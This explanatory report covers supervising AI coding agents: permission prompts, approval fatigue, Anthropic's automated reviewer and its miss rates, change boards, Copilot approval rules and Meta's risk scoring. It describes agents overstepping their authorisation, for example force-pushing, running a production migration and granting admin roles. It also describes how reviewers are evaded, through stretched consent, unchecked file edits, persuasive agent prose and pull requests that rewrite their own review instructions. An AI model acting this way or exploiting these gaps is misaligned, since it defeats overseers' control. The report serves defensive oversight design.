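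Suppose the shop tested its gift messages in production, using a script that placed 100 fully discounted orders a day for 12 days from three staff accounts. The developer asks the agent to delete those 1,200 test orders. The agent notices that the amount charged was zero for all of them and writes the condition `amount_charged = 0`. This matches only test orders in staging, but in production it matches 1.2 million orders, because it also includes every order that a customer paid for entirely with gift cards.

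The agent's login can't delete or hide orders. It submits its condition to a clean-up program, which runs the condition as a read-only query on production and saves the list of matching order numbers. The program then compares that list with limits the developer entered beforehand:

| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Orders only | Pass |
| Number of orders | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1.2 million: stop |
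| Orders from anyone but the three staff accounts | 0 | Nearly 1.2 million: stop |
| Orders placed outside the 12 test days | 0 | More than a million: stop |

If any check fails, the program stops the run before changing anything. It sends the developer the counts and twenty sample orders. The agent can submit a different condition but can't change the limits.

The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the agent's query. Here it comes from the test script, which can't have placed more than 1,200 orders. If the agent had counted the matches and entered that number as the limit, the comparison would have passed even with 1.2 million matches. The check on accounts matters because a wrong list can have the right length, as Atlassian's did.

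For a nightly clean-up, the shop could set the upper limit at one and a half times the past month's highest count. It should also set a fixed ceiling, perhaps 10,000 rows, that only the engineer can raise. The ceiling protects against a developer typing three extra zeros.

The developer sees gift-card orders among the samples, and the agent changes the condition to select only orders from the three staff accounts on the 12 dates. This time it matches 1,196 orders, because four of the test orders failed at the checkout. Every check passes, and the program hides only the orders on its saved list, skipping any that have changed since the dry run. It labels each hidden order with the job's number, so that a restore brings back only those orders. The developer restores one order to confirm that this works, then hides it again.

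The undo window is 35 days, because the shop's accountant reconciles orders once a month and might be the first to notice one missing. If the program hides the orders on 5 December, a separate program with its own login deletes them on 9 January, after checking that the list still contains 1,196 orders.

The clean-up program also has to avoid the shop's ordinary cancel function, which emails the customer and refunds the gift card. If the agent could call that function directly with its first condition, it might send nearly 1.2 million cancellation emails, and the undo window wouldn't unsend them.

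## Choosing which actions a person approves and which a program approves

The shop's clean-up program could stop the agent without a person because the developer had given it limits to check, such as 1,200 orders and three staff accounts. Most of an agent's actions have no such limits. Whether it should install a package, restart a service or delete a branch depends on what the developer meant by her request. Either she judges each action herself through permission prompts, or an automated reviewer judges it for her. In data Anthropic published in August 2026, the automated reviewer was far better than people at spotting dangerous commands, but independent tests suggest it does much worse when the request is vague.

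### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This could partly be because most commands are harmless, but the settings people choose are harder to explain that way. By June, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as covering everything. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

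Independent surveys have found a similar pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so actual review is probably worse than these figures suggest.

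Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Almost two-thirds often did so for at least one kind. This was true of 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the rest, a gap that could be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for use because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Neither survey used a representative sample.

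Developers who inspected diffs less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without checking them. A diff lists exactly what changed in each file, whereas a permission prompt usually shows only a command. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

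When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. If users reject plans for similar reasons, the 39% they reject are mostly plans that misread the task or take a poor approach, rather than dangerous ones. Rejecting them is still valuable, because only the users know what they wanted.

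### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they used Claude Code in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

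The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands each caught that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

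Requiring both the program and the person to approve a command reduces the number of missed commands only slightly, from 116 with the program alone to 110. This is partly because the two tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the program blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

The order of the two checks matters much more. If a person can overrule every block, as many teams would want, the program's 937 blocks become 937 prompts. Testers approved 800 of those commands, so only 137 would stay blocked. People might look harder at a command if they know the program has already blocked it, especially if they see few such prompts. But a team that lets tired users overrule blocks with one click could lose most of the benefit.

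The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue among people supervising coding agents, though other differences between short and long sessions may have contributed to the drop.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to the shop's engineer. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did best in it. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what to look for. Someone who has run the orders database for three years would probably notice a command to delete it more often than they did.

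The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless we also know how often the program blocks harmless ones.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data analysis, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

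These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't establish which group was safer. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 2,600 of the automatic ones. The manual group would contain 63 harmful sessions and the automatic group 62, making them about equally safe. Nothing suggests the real numbers looked like this, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

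People also choose their mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on Terraform, AWS or live APIs. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that can damage production, so they would show more serious harm even if people and the program were equally good at preventing it.

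The experiment avoids this problem because the testers and the program judged the same commands. The session data are useful mainly because they come from real work and don't contradict the experiment's results.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists found a similar effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the results of Wolfe and colleagues (2005), who studied people searching images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

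People are also more likely to miss a target when that particular kind of target is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dangerous commands resemble the rarest items, because they come in many forms and a developer may see any given form once in a career.

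Telling people to try harder, or slowing them down, is unlikely to solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the remedies that researchers have tried. Neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at removed the effect. A second searcher helped in one study but not in another. Planting extra targets helps, and the paper's own experiments suggest it works by making targets seem more common. But the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones.

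Looking for a letter on a screen is different from reading a shell command, so these percentages don't carry over, but the general pattern seems to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, where there was one dangerous command in a whole session. The tasks and participants were very different, and Yan described each action in plain language, so rarity is only one possible explanation for the difference.

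*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why even skilled people find it hard to supervise a machine. It describes industrial plants, where operators increasingly watched automatic controls instead of running the process themselves. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge noted that when very little happens, even highly motivated people can keep watching effectively for only about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also type a confirmation without noticing what they are approving.

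She also pointed out that companies automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and with more information. An operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. For a coding agent, this roughly means judging its plan.

She also observed that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Claude Code users also take over partway through when it hands control back after repeated blocks, possibly two hours into a task. They see a command without having followed the work that led to it, so they should read back through the session before answering.

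### How the automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer skips tools that can't change anything. It also skips edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that version control can restore them. It checks shell commands, requests to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine, unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them. Broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, stop applying in auto mode.

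The reviewer works in two stages:

1. A model reads the session and answers yes or no to whether it should block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt, and it doesn't reason before answering.
2. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

This saves money because most actions pass the first stage. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%.

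The 17% represents about nine misses out of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, which may well be the ones that a reviewer also finds hardest to catch.

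The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve something, for example by asserting that a server belonged to the user. It removed the output because a web page or file the agent read might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent overstepped.

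The reviewer can often judge an action from the user's request and the agent's command alone. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked it because the role didn't match the request. But if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

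Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after these changes. These rates can't be compared directly with the 17%, because Apollo designed its examples to be malicious, while the 52 cases came from agents trying to help. Many more people now rely on the reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

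### Stretched consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted apparent consent in the conversation without checking whether it covered the action.

In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user asked for a clean-up but not for a force-push. The reviewer may also treat approval of one action as approval of the next similar one.

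For example, the shop's agent might report that its migration worked in staging, and the developer might reply "great, go ahead", meaning that it can open a code review. The agent instead runs the migration on production. The reviewer recognises that changing a production database is risky, but takes the "go ahead" just before the command as approval and allows it.

People also treat consent as covering more than it does, but the developer knows what she meant by "go ahead", so she wouldn't make this particular mistake if she read the command. Anthropic says it has tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

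Independent tests suggest that this is a serious weakness when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks deliberately worded to leave the exact targets or the risk unclear. Agents made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because agents made more than a third of all the changes by editing files in the project folder, and those edits never reached the reviewer. Of the changes it did judge, the reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

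At the shop, an edit in the project folder is usually harmless because the pipeline still has to plan and apply it. The edit wouldn't usually be harmless if another program watched the folder and acted on every change.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In each product, the reviewer's block rates for authorised and unauthorised actions didn't differ significantly. The reviewers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer checked the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and missed 13, then 10, then 16.

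Calling these misses may seem unfair. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that no reviewer could have known, because it appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

A reviewer could still have detected that it lacked the information, and blocked the action or asked. Anthropic instructs its own reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a reviewer should have blocked the agent from deleting a colleague's files in response to a vague request. The test therefore shows that reviewers often guess when they should ask, but not how often they fail on ordinary work.

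### Writing down what the agent may touch

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the scope, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, in the development environment, for one component. They asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
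| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although making a reviewer stricter normally reduces one and increases the other. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't have this effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

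The agents also behaved better when the scope was stated. All three repeated the 128 tasks this way, and none proposed an unauthorised action. Qu and colleagues likewise found, in paired scenarios, that agents overstepped less when the request specified what they were allowed to do.

The scope sentences in the study came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A busy developer would sometimes write one that was incomplete or wrong. But a sentence naming the owner, the environment and the component takes only a few seconds to write, and the developer knows best what to include.

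Some errors remain even with a good scope. Codex rates each action on whether the user authorised it and how much harm it could do. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated poorly authorised but only medium-risk, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A reviewer should block any action outside the stated scope, even if it looks harmless.

Reviewers also miss unauthorised actions when command output is hidden from them. If the scope says "only Alex's jobs" and the command contains only a job number, the reviewer can't apply the rule. In a common test across nine models, reviewers with the scope but no output missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the output. Anthropic had good reasons to hide the output, because it can contain planted instructions. It might be safer for the harness to look up the job's owner and give the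 reviewer only that fact.

A scope has to settle some decisions in advance, though. Yan asked one group to set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted for approval, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action one by one. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 such actions, but overall the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan later recruited extra participants only for that group, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The result is still a reason to avoid a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules, because it leaves the same decisions to the same tired person.

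### Dividing the work

People should make a few decisions about whole pieces of work, and programs should make the many small ones. A decision suits a person if it comes up rarely enough for her to review it properly, if she can see what will change, and if it depends on information the program can't get.

Many developers already favor this approach. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who let agents review each other's work for several rounds before reading it themselves, because they think people and agents catch different errors.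 That wasn't true of Anthropic's dangerous commands, where people caught almost nothing that the program missed. It is much more plausible for a plan, because the reviewing agent doesn't know that the shop's advertisement goes out at eight.

The shop could divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they see | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and editing code in the project | A fixed rule that allows it | Nothing | Hundreds of times a day |
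| Installing packages, running scripts, changing things in staging | The automated reviewer | The request, its scope and the command | 150 times a day |
| Using a login that isn't the agent's own | A fixed rule that forbids it | Nothing | Rarely |
| What each task may touch | The developer | Her own request | A few times a day |
| Emailing customers | The developer | The text and the number of recipients | Once or twice a week |
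| Applying a Terraform plan | The engineer, after the pipeline's checks | The saved plan | Once or twice a day |

Companies in Vorwerck's collection have adopted some of the same rules. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured the reviewer never to approve messages to other people.

The automated reviewer will make some mistakes. At 150 actions a day for 250 working days, it reviews 37,500 actions a year. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, that's about 150 needless blocks a year, or three a week, and the agent can usually find another way. If one action in 5,000 is dangerous, which is a guess, there are seven or eight of those a year, and with a miss rate of 17%, about one gets through. Vague requests would make the misses more frequent. Because a dangerous action can get through, it makes sense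 to keep the agent in staging, with a login that can't reach anything the shop couldn't rebuild.

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes production changes themselves, even though its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers were clicking through dozens of prompts on somebody else's system, whereas Kunsman reviews a short session on infrastructure he is responsible for.

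The drawback of his method is that when he leaves auto mode, he replaces the automated reviewer with himself, although he could use both. The shop's pipeline uses both. A program holds any plan that contains a deletion, the engineer reads every plan whether or not the program has found anything, and neither can approve on behalf of the other.

The engineer should also count the approval requests she receives. If she has approved the last 200 requests of some kind without changing or rejecting any, she has probably stopped reading them, and planted tests could confirm this. She should then work out what she would have been checking for and have a program enforce it as a fixed limit. If she can't name anything, the team can drop the approval prompt.

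## Deciding how much change approval to require

Companies tend to add approvals after an outage, often from someone senior or outside the team. With agents, each added approval applies to far more changes. Most of the evidence on whether such approvals prevent failures comes from surveys.

### What a change advisory board does

A change advisory board is a group outside the team making a change that approves or rejects it before release. It might meet weekly to review proposed changes, ask how each team would reverse its change, and check that no two teams plan to work on the same system on the same night. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, says such approval processes aim to make changes less risky and to satisfy regulators, who typically want evidence that somebody authorised every change.

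A board can bring in information the tools don't have. If the shop had a board, someone from marketing could mention the television advertisement. A board is less suited to judging the change itself because, as DORA warns, people that far from the work might not understand the change's implications.

### What DORA's surveys found

DORA surveys people who build and run software about their teams' practices and results. Respondents estimate the results themselves. For example, LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software, quotes a survey question asking what percentage of changes to the respondent's main application go wrong. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* already drew on five years of studies and more than 30,000 responses, and its book *Accelerate* (2018) explains its methods.

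DORA uses the answers to sort teams into four levels of performance, and Fowler describes large differences between them in *State Of Dev Ops Report*. Elite teams deploy many times a day and report that fewer than 15% of changes fail. Low performers take months to deploy a change and report failure rates of 46% to 60%.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisations required formal approval of significant changes by an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower change fail rates.

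The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it looks, because the performance levels depend partly on speed and waiting for a board takes time. The lack of evidence linking boards to fewer failures matters more, since preventing failures is the main reason to have a board. DORA appears to contradict this when it writes that its earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because a few lines later DORA cites the same 2014 report to support its finding of no such benefit.

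DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that approvals slow releases down, so teams release changes in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. Suppose the shop makes 50 changes, each with an independent 2% chance of breaking something. If it releases them one at a time, each release has a 2% chance of failing, but if it releases them in tens, that chance rises to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

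The code contains the same number of faults either way, so part of this increase comes from counting releases instead of edits. But larger batches also make failures harder to handle. When one fails, the engineer has ten edits to check, and reversing the release removes the good changes along with the bad one.

The same arithmetic weakens the case against boards. If a board rejected half of the bad changes but released the remaining changes in batches of ten, its change fail rate would be almost 10%, compared with 2% for a team that had no board and released changes one at a time. A board could therefore catch many faults even if its company didn't report a lower change fail rate.

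### How far to trust the surveys

The surveys show that formal approval and poor performance occur together, but not which causes which. A company with unstable systems may set up an approval board because of its outages. DORA writes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, and warns that this makes things worse. But this habit would produce the same correlation even if boards helped a little.

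Regulation could also explain some of the correlation, if regulated companies have both more boards and older systems. DORA's 2018 report found high performers in both regulated and unregulated industries, but regulation could still make them less common.

The 2019 survey also covered changes made by people. Agents strengthen the argument about delay. If agents propose 120 changes each working day, a board that meets weekly has 600 to consider, and a two-hour meeting allows 12 seconds for each. But agents also weaken the alternative DORA recommends, review by a teammate plus automated tests, because that works best when the author understands the change and the teammate has time to read it.

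DORA still thinks boards are useful for telling teams about each other's changes and deciding when a release is worth a business risk. The shop could do this by having someone from marketing add advertisements to a calendar that the pipeline checks.

### AI adoption, speed and instability

DORA's more recent surveys cover AI, though not agents in particular. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July. It measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it. Among otherwise similar people, those with higher adoption reported faster delivery but more instability, which DORA measures by failed deployments and unplanned repair work.

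In DORA's 2024 research, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in delivery throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. A year later, *DORA 2025* found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but often still with lower stability (Harvey, 2025). Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

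These results are also self-reported and correlational, and 61% of the 2025 respondents said they never used AI in agent mode. The results are a reason to expect trouble when code arrives faster than a team can check it, but they don't measure what happens when agents deploy code.

In the model from DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI, the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post. A team with that increase that also doubled its changes from 50 to 100 a week would go from 2.5 failures a week to six.

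The post also gives two more dramatic figures, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. Both could be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with faster delivery. The figures probably come from different data, and neither is a good basis for planning.

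### The Amazon retail outages

In March 2026, news reports suggested that Amazon was adding approvals because of AI. Its retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage in which customers couldn't check out or see prices.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays Financial Times reporting on internal emails and briefing notes. One note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

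Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document and reported that somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval rules for engineers working with AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its cloud business, AWS, was not involved, though AWS had introduced peer review after a separate incident with its Kiro coding agent.

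Both accounts of the sign-off rule could be true, because a manager can announce a plan that the company doesn't carry out. The removed reference suggests that somebody at Amazon thought AI was a factor, but it isn't evidence that they were right. Amazon's specific public denial is better evidence of the current rules than a report of an email about a plan. But Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon introduced senior reviews, and it recommends them to other companies. Those companies shouldn't treat Amazon as a precedent.

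If Amazon's account is right, the reported rule might not have helped. It would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned getting the advice from an AI tool, and it would have worked only if the senior engineer had known that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have, and requiring approval would not fix that separate fault.

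### When the person who asked for a change approves it

Some approvals have to stay regardless of the survey findings, because rules on segregation of duties require them. DORA cites the payment card industry's security standard as an example. These rules are meant to prevent any one person from controlling a change from beginning to end. DORA considers review by a teammate enough, provided the system records who wrote each change and who approved it.

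That record can be misleading when an agent writes the change. Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to change how the shop pays refunds, then approves the result herself. The record shows two names, the agent's and hers, but one person decided both what to change and whether to accept it. If she were dishonest, or mistaken about how refunds work, nobody else would have had a chance to notice. The person who asked for a change therefore has to count as one of its authors.

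GitHub, where many teams store and review their code, applies this rule to its own Copilot agent. If a team requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can still click "approve", but another reviewer must approve it too. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells the requester that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" towards the required number.

GitHub states this rule only for Copilot. The shop gave its own agent a separate account, so the code store may treat the agent and the developer as separate users and count her approval. She can test this by asking the agent to propose a trivial change, approving it herself, and checking whether it can be merged.

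Teams can also lose the second person by letting Copilot approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. The approval announcement mentions no exception for changes Copilot wrote, so a team that turns approvals on should test whether Copilot can approve its own agent's work.

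Whoever writes a change may be able to influence its automated reviewer. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, according to GitHub, so a pull request can include new instructions for its own reviewer. Teams that let Copilot approve changes should not let it approve edits to instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`.

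### Reviewing only the riskiest changes

DORA counts treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers less time for the changes that need close review. Meta has published detailed work on an alternative, in which every code change gets a Diff Risk Score that estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious incident.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on past changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. They tested the models on about 181,000 later changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents. A simple statistical model used facts such as how many files a change touched, whether an earlier incident involved the same file, and how many previous changes the author had made. The best model was a language model trained on Meta's own code changes. Its inputs were each change's title, test plan and code.

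| Share of changes held for a closer look | Incident-causing changes among them: simple model | Best model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 5% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 10% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 50% |

The best model did nearly as well in another part of the company, where the riskiest tenth of changes contained 39.4% of those that caused incidents. A later Meta paper mentions catching 60% by flagging 10%, but only as an example of the score's goal, so 42.3% is the better figure to plan with.

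Holding a change for review doesn't ensure that reviewers will find its fault. Even in the riskiest tenth, only about one change in 140 had caused an incident, so reviewers would be looking for something rare. The incident-causing changes had probably all passed peer review already, since Meta normally requires it before deployment.

Meta first used the score to relax its change freezes. Low-risk changes go ahead during a freeze, while engineers with riskier changes can wait, make the change safer or ask a manager for an exception. Meta (2025) reports that this let through more than 10,000 changes during one event in 2024, with minimal impact on production. The shop could relax its Christmas freeze in the same way and let the agent correct a spelling mistake on a product page.

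Requiring an extra reviewer for risky changes seems to make authors more careful. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from Meta's riskiest 5%. Half followed the usual process. The other half got an additional expert reviewer and a warning that authors could bypass by giving a reason. In that half, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Processing time rose by only 0.45%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey. But the trial measured risk scores and reviewers' behaviour, not incidents, and some authors may have learned to lower the score without making the change safer.

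*Skipping human review for safe changes* has weaker evidence behind it. Meta needed to do something, because its developers were each producing 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and agents accounted for most of the increase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that can approve some changes without a person. For most changes written by AI, it works like this:

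1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including anything covered by the US law on financial reporting controls.
2. The risk score must be low enough. Sources of changes with good safety records can qualify with any score in the safest half, and others need one in the safest fifth.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must find no risks and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
4. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then joins the main code.

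Meta also limits how many changes each set of agent instructions can get through in a day. A set is ineligible if it has even one production incident on its record from the past 60 days.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them into the main code. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that difference could come from selection, since RADAR handles changes that Meta already considers safe. In the 2024 test, before RADAR was involved, the safer half of changes contained 11.5% of the incident-causing ones, about an eighth as many as the riskier half. A fair test would randomly send some of RADAR's low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

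Companies should also be careful about using a risk score built on people's changes to rate agents' changes. Meta's simple model uses the author's number of previous changes, and an agent's account could reach thousands within weeks without the agent knowing the code any better. The language model reads the title and test plan, which the agent writes, so the agent's wording could affect the score. Anthropic hides its agent's prose from its automated reviewer to prevent this kind of influence, and a risk score may need the same protection.

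### A queue of 120 changes a day

Suppose the shop's agents propose 120 code changes a day, and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, or ten hours each for the engineer and the developer. If they could spare two hours a day between them, they would review 12 changes, and the backlog would grow by 108 a day.

Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take exactly those two hours. To estimate what they would miss, assume that Meta's figures apply to the shop. Over 250 working days, the agents make 30,000 changes, of which 0.17%, or 51, would cause a serious incident:

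| What people review | Hours a day | Dangerous changes they see in a year | Dangerous changes they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 51 | 0 |
| Riskiest half | 10 | 45 | 6 |
| Riskiest tenth | 2 | 22 | 29 |
| Riskiest twentieth | 1 | 13 | 38 |
| A random tenth | 2 | 5 | 46 |

If people reviewed only the riskiest tenth of changes, more than half of the dangerous ones would get through unread. Reviewers would also miss some of the dangerous changes they did read, and if they recognised half, they would stop 11 of the 51. The real number of failures might be higher still, because Meta's 0.17% includes only failures that got past human review, and a shop that stopped reviewing the other 108 changes a day would also let through faults that reviewers would have caught.

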